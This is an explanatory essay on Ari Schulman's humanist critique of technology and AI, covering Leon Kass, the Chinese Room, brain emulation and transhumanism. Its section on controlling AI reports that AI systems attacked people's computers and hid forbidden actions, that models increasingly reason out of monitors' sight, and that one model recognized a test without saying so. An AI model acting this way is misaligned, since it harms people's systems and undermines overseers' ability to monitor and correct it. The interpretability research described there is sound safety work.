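# Ari Schulman's humanist philosophy of technology and critique of AI

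## Schulman, The New Atlantis and Leon Kass on human limits

Ari N. Schulman is an American journalist who edits *The New Atlantis*, a quarterly journal about technology and society. Since 2009 he has written about whether a computer could have a mind, the wish to re-engineer human beings, and the chatbots that followed ChatGPT. His work belongs to humanist technology criticism, in which critics judge a technology by its effect on human character, relationships and purposes as well as its safety and usefulness.

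The University of Texas's School of Civic Leadership, where Schulman is journalist-in-residence, says he has degrees in English and computer science, was a research assistant in the Opinion department of the New York Times, and worked at Cycorp. Cycorp is the company behind Cyc, a reasoning system whose makers wrote common-sense knowledge into it by hand. By 2009 Schulman was an assistant editor at The New Atlantis and, as First Things noted, a co-founder with Charles T. Rubin of its blog Futurisms. In *A Note to Our Readers* (2017), the journal announced that Schulman, who had been senior editor and executive editor, would succeed Adam Keiper as editor.

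He argues mostly against three ideas. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and the bounds of intelligence. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really think, understand and feel. Each implies a view of what a human being is, which readers can easily miss if they ask only whether a technology is safe or who will get access to it.

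### A journal about dehumanization

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, founded The New Atlantis in 2003, while Americans were arguing over cloning and embryonic stem cells. It is named after Francis Bacon's 1627 fable about an island society with advanced science. *Our Purpose*, by the editors of The New Atlantis, identifies the threat of dehumanization as the core anxiety about technology. It criticizes public debate for keeping to a few categories (autonomy, privacy, rights, corporate misbehaviour, disparate impact) and calls for it to also address dignity, degradation, what the generations owe one another, and what a good life is.

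*Who Is The New Atlantis For?*, Schulman's 2023 anniversary essay for The New Atlantis, mentions the realization that the digital world, which was supposed to connect people, is making them lonelier and angrier. A lonely user of a social network may have consented to everything, kept his data private and received the same service as everyone else. Nobody has violated his rights, so his loneliness doesn't count as a harm in the usual vocabulary of consent, privacy and equal treatment.

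In winter 2021 Schulman signed an *Editor's Note* with much the same statement of purpose. It added that laws and political victories would not be enough and that the journal must aim mainly at culture, including the questions people fail to ask. Both texts call for renewed confidence in building technologies that relieve suffering and increase prosperity. In the 2023 essay Schulman counts among his readers both "builders", who care most about technology's benefits, and "conservers", who care most about its drawbacks. He points to the stem cell fight, in which the journal's writers opposed destroying embryos for medical use and also promoted alternatives, a policy he credits with encouraging the breakthrough of induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make without embryos.

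### What Kass thinks is wrong with enhancement

The fullest early statement of what the journal meant by dehumanization came from Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2002 to 2005. His *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* appeared in the first issue, in spring 2003. (The contents page of The New Atlantis (2003) also lists an essay by Rubin on AI as a project to make human beings extinct, so machine minds were on the agenda from the start.)

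Kass would rather ask which uses of biotechnical power are good than whether a use is therapy, which treats disease, or enhancement, which alters normal workings. He begins by giving up that distinction, which most people rely on, because he finds it too blurred to support moral judgments. If a doctor may give growth hormone to a child with dwarfism, why not to one who is merely very short and unhappy about it? And once short people reach average height, people of average height become the short ones and can make the same claim.

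He then works through the objections Americans usually raise. Safety matters, but free people accept risks for things they want, and the hard case is a drug that works and does no harm. Unfairness matters in sport and examinations, but most of life is not a contest. Kass imagines "erotogenin", a drug that mimics the feeling of falling in love, and says it would matter to him if a woman said she loved him only because she had taken it. He treats unequal access as a real policy problem but an odd complaint about something dehumanizing, like grumbling that the portions of contaminated food are too small. He finds the objection about freedom closest to the real concern. Parents may impose their designs on children, and a practice that many adopt can become compulsory for others, as when a football lineman must face opponents on steroids. Kass also fears sameness, because millions of free choices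 will serve the same few common desires. He thinks people would remain uneasy even if a treatment were safe, open to all, and taken by an adult under no pressure, and he spends the rest of the essay asking whether they would be right.

Part of Kass's answer concerns the attitude of mastery. Following C. S. Lewis, he argues that people who can change human nature without knowing what is worth changing it into have not mastered anything, because they are acting on whim or appetite. The political philosopher Michael Sandel had suggested, in a paper for Kass's council, that enhancers fail to appreciate life as a gift. Kass agrees but finds this insufficient, because smallpox and Alzheimer's disease are given too. Deciding which gifts to keep requires more than gratitude; it requires an account of what is good in human nature. Kass turns here to dignity, by which he means the worth found in living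 well as an embodied, mortal human being.

Kass's objection to bypassing effort applies specifically to interventions that break the link between what people do and what they become. He accepts artificial means in general, which people have used since the needle and the fig leaf. He also accepts drugs that steady a neurosurgeon's hand or keep a learner alert, because the surgeon still operates and the learner still learns. He does think that struggle forms character and that a drug against fear does not make anyone brave, but he says this is not his deepest reason. Someone who practises facing frightening things can understand why the fear shrinks, and someone whose mood lifts when a friend arrives knows what the mood is about. A pill lifts the mood without providing such a reason, and choosing to take it does not make the person the agent of the change. Kass remarks that using a calculator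 does not make him a knower of arithmetic, and asks whether a chip that loaded a physics textbook into his brain would make him a knower of physics. His question draws on Aristotle's view that happiness is an activity, the exercise of one's own powers, which implies that the result without the activity is not what one wanted.

Kass also examines the goals themselves, the ageless body and the untroubled soul. He asks the reader to suppose that everybody has an ageless body. In that world, sons would never surpass their fathers in strength, the old would have little reason to make way, and the young would take longer to grow up. Death would come without warning, and people would find it harder to accept with no decline to prepare them. He also argues that in each person's life, seriousness, love, the taste for beauty and the wish for children all depend on knowing that time is short. The Point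 recalls his reading of Hawthorne's "The Birthmark", a story about a scientist obsessed with removing a mark from his wife's face. Kass saw the mark as a sign of her mortality and thought that to want it gone was ultimately to wish her out of existence. On the untroubled soul, he holds that a person who has watched a murder ought to remember it as horrible, and that someone who cannot grieve has not loved.

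The argument about means is the better of the two because it explains why the same person might welcome a drug against drowsiness and refuse one that simulates love, without relying on forecasts as the argument about ageing does. Kass asserts that vigorous old people would keep the young immature, but his only support is the suggestion that longer lives have arguably had this effect already. He had also said that social consequences could not settle the question for an individual, yet his case against the ageless body starts from what would happen if everyone chose it. A person who wants thirty more healthy years for herself could accept his predictions about society and reply that they are a reason for better rules about retirement.

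### Repugnance and its critics

Kass builds an essay on unease because of a view he had defended a few years earlier. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued for a ban on human cloning after the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly; a first version had run in The New Republic in 1997. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he thinks, revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His example is incest between father and daughter, even with consent. Nobody has an argument that fully accounts for the horror of it, he argues, but we do not conclude that the horror is baseless. A person who explained the wrong by the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point.

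Kass calls widespread revulsion prima facie evidence of a violation, which other evidence could in principle outweigh. But he puts the burden of argument entirely on those who would dismiss it, which is a large demand. He then tries to explain part of the revulsion at cloning. He argues that a clone's identity would be confused because she would be her own parent's twin, that cloning turns begetting into manufacture, and that it gives the makers a despotic hold over a child whose genetic makeup they chose.

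Critics reply that disgust has a bad record. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has pressed this objection hardest. Her *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) discusses Kass alongside Lord Devlin, the English judge who thought public disgust a proper ground for law. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, she contrasts disgust with anger. She argues that a parent whose child has been murdered can give reasons for anger that a stranger can come to share, while a man who finds gay men disgusting has no reasons to give, so others either feel the same disgust or don't. Goldin (2023), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, likewise finds that the appeal to repugnance is too easily used to defend irrational bias. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* (2025) reports the related charge that evolved reactions to spiders and filth are no basis for public policy.

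Kass already replies to this in the cloning essay. He does not claim that all disgust is wise, and he argues that failing to justify a feeling completely does not discredit it, since otherwise the horror of incest would be discredited too. This is fair, but it gives no way to tell the crucial cases from the others. Nussbaum's example also bears on Kass's own essay, where he counts feminism and the gay rights movement among the changes that have made cloning easier to accept. A reader who thinks those changes were gains has a reason to distrust repugnance as a guide. It seems safest to treat repugnance as a prompt to look for reasons, and then to judge by the reasons. Kass mostly does this in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, where he asks whether there is wisdom in the repugnance and admits how hard it is to turn into sound argument.

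A separate objection is that "dignity" adds nothing to respect for autonomy. Kass calls the position behind this objection liberal. It holds that conduct is moral if everyone involved has given informed consent and nobody suffers bodily harm, and that any further worry is merely "symbolic". Kass answers that consent settles who may decide, but not whether the choice is good. He says that an elite can dehumanize itself, and asks whether anyone would want to live as one of the privileged Alphas in Huxley's *Brave New World*, who enjoy every advantage of their society.

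Some of Kass's worries can be restated as concerns about autonomy, including pressure to conform and a child's subjection to her parents' design. His worry about an adult who freely and knowingly takes a pill for contentment and loses the capacity to grieve cannot, because no one has overridden her will. If she has lost something of value, the loss is to her dignity rather than her autonomy. But whether she has depends on Kass's picture of a flourishing life, and a liberal who rejects that picture has no reason to invoke dignity.

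### The same method applied to AI

In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, launched a Council on AI Ethics modeled on the one Kass had chaired. *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* (Gervasini, 2026) reports that its director, M. Anthony Mills, said the aim was a forum for debate, not an artificial consensus. The council's founding document appeared in The New Atlantis that summer. In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd, Drexel and Elmore say the idea that gut reactions are worthy starting points for ethics goes back to Aristotle, and they credit Kass with applying it to technology. They claim less for those reactions than he did, arguing that feelings of unease "may provoke more than they prove" and do not shift the burden of argument.

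They tell a story, notice the discomfort it causes, and ask exactly what is troubling about it. Calvin Alexander, seventy, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, was preparing for a parole hearing in Louisiana when officials told him that a computed risk score had made him ineligible. A reader might object that the score was wrong about him, that nothing he had done in prison could change it, or that no person had made the decision. A more accurate algorithm would address only the first objection, so it matters which one the reader holds.

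Boyd and colleagues contrast this with the case of Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame. Delivery robots spare her from depending on others for every meal, ChatGPT writes mathematics exercises that her screen reader can read, and an app describes her surroundings. They are uneasy about a society in which kindness has become so unreliable that machines must replace it, but they concede that many people would think it churlish to refuse her the help. The unease does not prevail in this case, which is some evidence that the method can lead to more than one answer.

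Boyd and colleagues go further than Kass in their concern about technologies outside the body. In 2003 he distinguished drugs and implants from telephones and the internet, arguing that people can in principle see a technology working on them and walk away as long as it does not become part of their body or mind. By that test, a chatbot should worry him less. Boyd and colleagues reply in effect that habit can change people as an implant would, because people become what they repeatedly do, and a technology that a whole culture adopts can become a second nature too deep to notice. Their counterpart to Kass's calculator is the pastor who has AI write the sermon. The sermon may be better built, but the pastor gets no practice in reflection.

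This is a claim about slow change in character, and the evidence for it is thin. The cited research, by the AI company Anthropic, covered 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a potential for severe disempowerment, in which the user's own judgement is fundamentally compromised, in one of every few thousand conversations, and milder cases in about one in sixty. The figures show that the problem exists, but they cover too short a period to measure what years of conversations do to a person.

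### How much of this is Schulman's

The council lists Schulman among its nineteen members as editor of The New Atlantis. Three other people wrote the founding document, and the American Enterprise Institute's *AI Ethics Council* page states that members do not speak for the institute. His membership is good evidence that he thinks the project worthwhile, but it does not commit him to all of the project's judgements, let alone to everything Kass has written.

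Schulman says little about Kass in his own voice. In the 2023 anniversary essay, he recalls that the columnist William Safire wrote to praise the first issue, especially Kass's "mind-unboggling" essay against using biotechnology to conquer death. Safire also warned the editors not to let an "anti-Promethean mindset" confine them to one point of view. Schulman reports the praise with evident pride and calls the warning good advice.

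The same essay also criticizes some of the journal's own friends. Many critics trace the trouble with technology to a wrong turn by Bacon and Descartes, and Schulman thinks this story explains quite a lot. But he complains that it "still imagines an innocent form of science and technology" waiting to be recovered, and he doubts that there ever was one. He wants the journal to distrust every kind of utopia, including those of the anti-utopians. Kass, who warns against the dream of perfection and wants to preserve a natural human life cycle, could accept most of this, though Schulman gives no sign here of sharing Kass's case for mortality.

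Any further link between Schulman and Kass has to be inferred. The purpose statement that Schulman signed in 2021 uses Kass's vocabulary of dignity and the generations, and it shares his refusal to treat the body as raw material. Schulman had been editor for more than three years, so he presumably kept this language deliberately. But his two main essays on AI, from 2009 and 2023, do not name Kass, and the earlier one starts with the question of what a computer program is, which is far from Kass's concerns with birth, ageing and death.

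## The 2009 essay "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers"

Many people who expect computers to think describe the mind as software running on the brain's hardware. In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, Schulman (2009) complains that they rarely check this comparison against how computers work. Terms like "software" have exact meanings in computer science because engineers built the things these terms describe. Schulman therefore explains what a computer does before discussing minds, using the example of an office worker whose boss wants a shelf of books alphabetized.

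### From a bookshelf to a black box

In selection sort, the worker finds the book that comes first alphabetically, swaps it into first place, and repeats the process with the remaining books until none are left. With four books this takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons. With n books it takes n(n − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for a hundred. In quicksort, the worker picks a book at random, moves the books that precede it alphabetically to its left and the rest to its right, and then sorts each group the same way. This takes about 650 comparisons on average for a hundred books. The boss sees a messy shelf before and a tidy one after, and can tell which method the worker used only by how long it took.

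To the boss, the worker is a black box, a system he knows only by what goes in and what comes out. Programmers use black boxes everywhere because this lets them replace a slow method with a fast one without changing the rest of the program, or run the same program on processors that work differently inside.

Black boxes built on other black boxes form layers, each a level at which one can describe the same machine. Schulman lists a home computer's layers from the user interface down through the programming language, the machine's instructions, the processor design and the logic gates to the transistors. He calls each layer causally closed, meaning that one can explain everything that happens in it without mentioning the others. "The file opened because I clicked on it" is a complete explanation, and so is a very long account of transistors switching on and off. Since neither is truer, he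 thinks it wrong to say that a computer is "just" ones and zeroes.

Reconstructing a higher layer from a lower one can be impossible in practice. Schulman imagines a friend giving someone a list of instructions, each about as simple as deciding whether two numbers are equal. That person could follow every instruction correctly and never find out that he had been sorting books.

### Layers that engineers build and layers that people impose

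Schulman's main claim is that computers have separable layers because engineers designed them that way, whereas nobody designed the brain. Physics, chemistry, biology and psychology are also layers of description, but people impose them on nature to understand it. He argues that if nature were built like a computer, biologists could explain living things completely without chemistry, and chemists could do without physics, but neither can. A description of a hot stone cooling in a pond can be useful without following the stone's molecules, but a complete description has to include them. So the mind may not be separable from the brain as a program is from its hardware, and people who say it is need to argue for it.

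The argument is about computation, and it leaves open whether strong AI is possible. Schulman thinks decades of failure suggest that no procedure could describe the mind completely, but he treats this as an unsettled empirical question. He names neither Kass nor Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had been attacking the idea of the mind as a program since the 1960s.

The humanist Schulman does quote is Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum described standing in silence with his wife over their sleeping children, and took the moment as a sign that some of life can't be captured by words or computation. Schulman compares him with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who concluded that people are "mere machines" because the molecules of the body follow rules. Schulman thinks both made the same mistake. Weizenbaum was talking about the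 highest level of the mind and Brooks about the lowest, and each assumed that what was true at his level was true at the other. But the mind might be like a machine at one level and not at another. This argument is unusual for a journal with Kass's concerns, since Schulman doesn't treat a father's feeling for his children as settling what a computer can do.

### The Turing test and AI's retreat from reason

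In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Schulman thinks AI researchers turned a way of guessing at thought into a definition of it. He calls the test "an admission of ignorance" because nobody can observe another being's experience, so people rely on outward signs, and conversation is one of the best. A worker still uses some method even if the boss can predict the results perfectly, and a perfect account of what people say and do would likewise leave out what it is like to be them. We cannot say that a teddy bear loves a child, even if it comforts her as well as a person could.

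Turing's own view differs slightly. Schulman quotes his remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and a meaningless question has no hidden answer to be ignorant of. Schulman also groups functionalists with behaviourists. But a functionalist holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, including its role among other states inside the system, and so can agree with him that outward behaviour isn't enough. His objection works best against people who would accept any convincing imitation, such as the makers of robots with expressive faces who said their machines had real emotions.

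If the mind is a program, researchers need to know which level of the mind contains the program and which part of the brain runs it. Schulman reads the history of AI as a series of answers that each place the program at a lower level. In 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon created Logic Theorist, which proved theorems by imitating how people solve problems. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference held that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence once someone had described it precisely. On this view the program was reason itself, and the brain hardly mattered. By the late 1970s researchers were finding that they could not describe precisely enough how to recognize an object or follow a children's story.

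Researchers turned to general learning methods. A face-recognition program takes in many pictures labelled as containing faces, measures a large number of their properties, and finds which ones predict a face in a new picture, without being given a definition of a face. Finally, some of those who still wanted a thinking machine proposed to reproduce the mind by copying the brain neuron by neuron. Schulman describes this as achieving artificial intelligence without understanding intelligence at all.

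Schulman is right about what researchers gave up in explanation, but their retreat was a poor indication of which methods would work. In 2009 he could say that children's stories were still too hard for computers. Language models now handle them easily because of the learning methods he placed halfway down that retreat. He also argued that the longer people failed to describe the mind as a procedure, the more confident everyone should be that no one could. But a trained network is a procedure that runs on an ordinary digital computer, and no person wrote it or could have written it. Our failure to describe an ability is therefore weaker evidence than he supposed that a program can't have it. A program might still have all the abilities without having a mind, which is what the debate over the Chinese Room is about.

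### Three claims in the Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and pass back answers so good that they think he understands. He doesn't, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program with the same rules wouldn't either.

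Schulman finds three claims here that Searle's friends and enemies usually treat as one:

- A machine that copies the formal steps people use does not thereby understand what people understand. A graphing calculator solves equations, but few would say it knows mathematics.
- A program could seem to understand without understanding.
- No computer program could ever account for a mind.

Schulman finds the point about calculators uncontroversial, and his reading of the Turing test already commits him to accepting that a program could seem to understand when it doesn't. But he rejects the claim about all programs. Searle's original target was a program by Roger Schank that answered basic questions about simple stories, and Schulman argues that if one program only seems to understand, it doesn't follow that the same is true of every other. A program that could hold a long and convincing conversation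 would be immensely more complex than Schank's.

Searle has a better answer to this than Schulman allows. The man will learn no Chinese by following the rulebook, whatever program it contains, so Searle isn't generalizing from a single case. His difficulty is showing that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese either, since defenders of strong AI reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system may understand. Searle said they were assuming what they had to prove. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said the same about Searle, and Schulman thinks both were right.

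His account of layers helps explain why the dispute stalled. The instructions for comparing numbers contain nothing about titles or shelves, but carrying them out sorts the books. Likewise, a program might contain nothing that describes a thought and still give rise to thinking when it runs. Despite its title, the essay thus defends the possibility of strong AI against its best-known opponent.

A follower of Searle could use one of Schulman's own remarks against him. Earlier in the essay, Schulman says that a computer, as a physical object, does arithmetic no more than a falling ball does physics. It does arithmetic only under a code that people have chosen. If sorting and arithmetic depend on an interpreter, they are poor models for a mind, which presumably can think without anyone else interpreting it. Schulman does not address this problem, which seems to me harder than the one he raises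 against Searle.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole-brain emulation means copying a brain's structure into a computer so that the copy behaves as the brain did. Some transhumanists hope to outlive their bodies this way. The plan needs a basic unit to copy, and the usual candidate is the neuron, which receives and sends electrical signals. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells with chips with exactly the same inputs and outputs. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn said, the person would go on talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it.

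Schulman agrees that this would be absurd if the neuron is a black box. If it isn't, the surgeons would be killing the patient one cell at a time. An engineer who copies a processor can look up its specification, but nobody can supply one for a neuron, so scientists have to infer it from observation and can never be sure it is complete. He asks whether a duplicate processor would be good enough if it were right 95% of the time, or 99.9%, when a program runs billions of instructions.

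If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, then at 99.9% accuracy per step the copy has a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing n steps without error, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.005% for 10,000. To have an even chance of completing a billion steps, it could make no more than about one error in 1.4 billion.

But one misfiring neuron doesn't ruin a brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) accept that the brain probably has chaotic dynamics, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and that any copy would therefore drift away from the original. They point out, though, that people can think despite the noise in their brains. If the copy's errors are smaller than that noise, it will do something the original might also have done. This is a good reply to the multiplication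 above, which assumes that the copy must repeat the original step by step. The reply is weaker for errors that all push in the same direction. For example, if a copy's connections strengthened a little too easily, its errors might stay within the noise from one second to the next but still make it a different person over a year.

Sandberg and Bostrom also discuss layers, which they call scale separation. When processes differ enough in size or speed, the larger or slower ones can become insensitive to the details of the smaller or faster ones. Physicists can accurately simulate how the light in a laser grows and decays without simulating its atoms, but in turbulence they have to follow the small motions to predict the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one usable cut-off between the atom and the whole, and they say that emulation is infeasible if it has none.

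They therefore agree with Schulman about what would make the project fail. Their laser is a problem for his contrast between engineered and imposed layers, because engineers build lasers but no engineer arranged for the light to depend so little on the atoms. Computers don't fully fit the contrast either, since an overheated processor can crash a browser for reasons that no description of the browser includes. It seems better to say that layers separate to varying degrees, and that neuroscientists have to find out how well they separate in the brain.

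Schulman thought the evidence pointed to a "tangled hierarchy". The mind survives the steady replacement of the brain's particles, which suggests some independence from the lower levels, but those levels still matter because chemical imbalances can cause mental disorders. Eric Mandelbaum later made a similar case in more detail in *Everything and More*, an article in The Journal of Philosophy. He asks whether a connectome, the map of connections between neurons, would be enough to reproduce a mind, since it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can calm or excite people, probably without altering the connectome.

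This is a strong argument against relying on the wiring alone. It is weaker against the 2008 roadmap, because most experts at the workshop behind it expected to need more than wiring. Their estimates ranged from models of individual neurons firing to models that track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals inside cells. Two thought that early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes. Kurzweil expected that having to model a lower level would delay the project by only a decade or two, but Schulman feared that the search for the right level might continue down to elementary particles.

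Researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call this a central unresolved question and say that most models still leave out neuromodulation. They also distinguish imitating from replicating, as Schulman does. A language model trained on someone's diary may copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

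Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists the components he thinks any emulation must have, including wiring that changes with experience, and says that no existing model has all of them. The best work on four species shows how far there is to go:

| Species | Neurons | What researchers had by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete wiring diagrams; recordings of about half the neurons at once, for a few minutes |
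| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete wiring diagrams; a model that reproduces feeding and grooming, with most of the virtual brain silenced |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Models of single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | A simulation at 1/120 of real speed, with wiring extrapolated from a coarse brain scan |

Schons now thinks a good emulation of a fly-sized brain could arrive in three to eight years and a human one by the late 2040s, though he says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any particular individual. The main obstacle is now a lack of measurements to set the models' parameters, rather than hardware. This is close to Schulman's complaint that nobody can look up a neuron's specification.

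### Controlling what nobody understands

Schulman ended the essay by predicting that if people achieve AI without understanding intelligence or separating it into layers or modules, they "will have no idea how to control it" and will be unable to shape, improve or use it. He was thinking mainly of copied brains, but large language models are a fair test of the general claim, because engineers design the network and the training but nobody writes the resulting abilities.

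Schulman was wrong about use and improvement. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, and speed up research on AI itself. Schulman assumed that people have to take a thing apart before they can improve it, but training requires only a measure of success and a way to adjust the network to score higher. Farmers similarly bred better cattle before anyone knew about genes.

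Whether developers can control AI models is harder to judge. Training gives them considerable influence over a model's behavior, so "no idea" is too strong. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long sought a full account of a model's mechanisms, broken down into understandable parts, which is very close to what Schulman said was necessary. The team has now moved much of its effort to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

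One reason for the move is a weakness in treating models as black boxes. Developers can watch for trouble by reading a model's answers and its written reasoning, but Lindsey worries that this will catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working this way than earlier Claude models. So an improvement Schulman thought impossible has made it harder to control models, as he worried it would be. The AI Security Institute warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and that some of the most useful could become less effective.

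The alternative is to look inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of its internal activity into ordinary text, and another to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the original information the text must carry. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method found signs that the model had recognized a test without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other means. Researchers thus gained a partial understanding of the system after it was built, an order of events Schulman had not allowed for.

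Researchers who study a trained network are like the person in Schulman's example who receives the list of number comparisons and tries to work out what the arithmetic is for. How far they can succeed is disputed. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, thinks they can. His working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is that most neurons in large models are already understandable. He estimates that about 90% of those in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. A famous neuron in an older image model seemed to respond to both cats and cars for no reason, but he now says it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

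The same summary quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the top models. Cammarata's figure and Hilton's may conflict less than they appear to, because Cammarata is counting neurons with a recognizable job and Hilton is describing the workings of the whole model. Someone who knew what every neuron responded to would still have to find out how thousands of them combine when a model hides what it has done.

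## Against transhumanism and "friendly" AI, 2009 to 2014

Schulman's 2009 essay left open whether a computer could think, and so also whether anyone should want one to. He took up the second question later that year on Futurisms, the New Atlantis blog about transhumanism and the singularity. He and Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, were its lead authors, and other editors and guests also contributed. The New Atlantis' *Selected Futurisms Posts* runs from October 2009 to March 2014 and covers cloning, cosmetic surgery and whole-brain emulation.

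### Two kinds of doubt

In the opening post, The New Atlantis promised "civil skepticism" for two reasons. The futurists' technical claims often seemed to rest on wishes rather than a rigorous assessment of what is possible. More importantly, their hopes revealed a mistaken view of the human person and political community, which the post called "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian". The movement was small, but the blog's founders thought it worth answering because it grew out of the aims of modern science, and because life could change drastically even if only a few of its predictions came true.

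The doubt about aims has to hold even without the technical doubt, which would disappear if the technology worked. *Humanism and Transhumanism*, a New Atlantis essay by neither Schulman nor Rubin, explains why this makes the critic's job harder. Critics could tell earlier utopians, such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that human nature would defeat their plans. That reply doesn't work against people who plan to change human nature, so the critic now has to show that some human limits are worth keeping.

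Rubin had argued in this way since the journal's first issue. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* he discussed writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to intelligent machines replacing human beings. Rubin did not rest his case on a technical obstacle, because nobody knows the limits of human ingenuity in advance. He supposed that the machines would work and asked whether the result would be good. Moravec and others made this future attractive by promising things that people value, such as endless life and the resurrection of the dead. But Rubin argued that beings with perfect memories, new senses and no bodies might value none of these. He compared us to the lemur-like ancestor of human beings, which could not have imagined a good human life and would react to our world with fear.

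The comparison is not enough to support Rubin's argument. If people cannot judge the machines' world to be better than ours, they cannot judge it to be worse either, and the lemur's fear would have been a poor reason to prevent humans from evolving. Rubin's argument is stronger when he asks who would enjoy the new life. A man of 45 is already not quite the person he was at 16, and a mind moved into a machine would change far more. If it changed so much that the original person no longer existed, he would not have escaped death.

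The physicist Mark Gubrud developed this point in a guest post on Futurisms. He argued that anyone who claims a person can move from a brain to a computer has to say what moves. Moravec called it a "pattern", which Gubrud thought was a substitute for the soul that transhumanists say they don't believe in. Without it, there is only a copy, and the scan that produces the copy destroys the original. When a reader asked why people survive the constant replacement of the proteins in their cells, Gubrud answered that a person is one body, continuous from birth to death. This is a strong argument against scanning and copying, but it is less decisive against Moravec's own scenario, in which a surgeon replaces a conscious patient's neurons a few at a time, because that change is also continuous.

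*Humanism and Transhumanism* adds a reason that does not depend on personal identity. People develop an inner life, it argues, by facing needs and moods they did not choose and reflecting on them. Someone who could order a new temperament the way one orders a car would have less to reflect on. The essay also faults the futurists' politics, raising two worries that get stronger as the technology improves. Many libertarians support enhancement as a matter of individual choice, but the essay shares Kass's fear that it would become compulsory in practice. It adds that a society that had to guard against hostile AI or runaway nanotechnology would probably need a very intrusive government.

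### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, had already replied to such critics, including Kass, in his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He distinguishes dignity as a moral status, the equal claim every person has to basic respect, from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility, which people have in different degrees. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses, and that respecting them would take nothing away from human beings.

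Bostrom also denies that human nature deserves protection simply because it is ours. Malaria and dementia are natural, and so are tendencies to cruelty and murder. A hunter-gatherer might already regard modern people as posthuman, yet modern people have not lost their moral status through medicine and learning. He reads *Brave New World* as a story about rulers who deliberately stunt their subjects' minds, which is the opposite of enhancing them.

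Bostrom's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that altered people would deserve less respect. It doesn't settle the dispute with Kass, who ties dignity to living well as a mortal, embodied being. Bostrom can agree that living well matters but deny that it requires ageing and death. Aubrey de Grey, an anti-ageing researcher on Bostrom's side, went further in a debate introduced by Cato Unbound, arguing that people have a duty to "fight aging to the death". Neither argument addresses the political worry that people who deserve full respect may still have no real choice about whether to be enhanced.

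### Schulman at the Singularity Summit

Schulman blogged live from the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. Flavorwire's *Man vs. Machine* (2009) put attendance at over 800 and quoted Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute, which organized the event. Vassar said that after the singularity humans would be as powerless as jellyfish are now.

Schulman was impatient with most of the first day. In his wrap-up, which The New Atlantis (2009) published that evening, he complained that the talks were too short for their technical detail and that many speakers had tacked a few words about the singularity onto lectures written for other audiences. He highly praised the philosopher David Chalmers for going straight to what would decide whether a singularity happens, but found his remarks on ethics "rather suspect". A reader compared the singularity to the Rapture, the moment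 when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Schulman partly agreed, but said the difference is that transhumanists want to bring about the singularity themselves.

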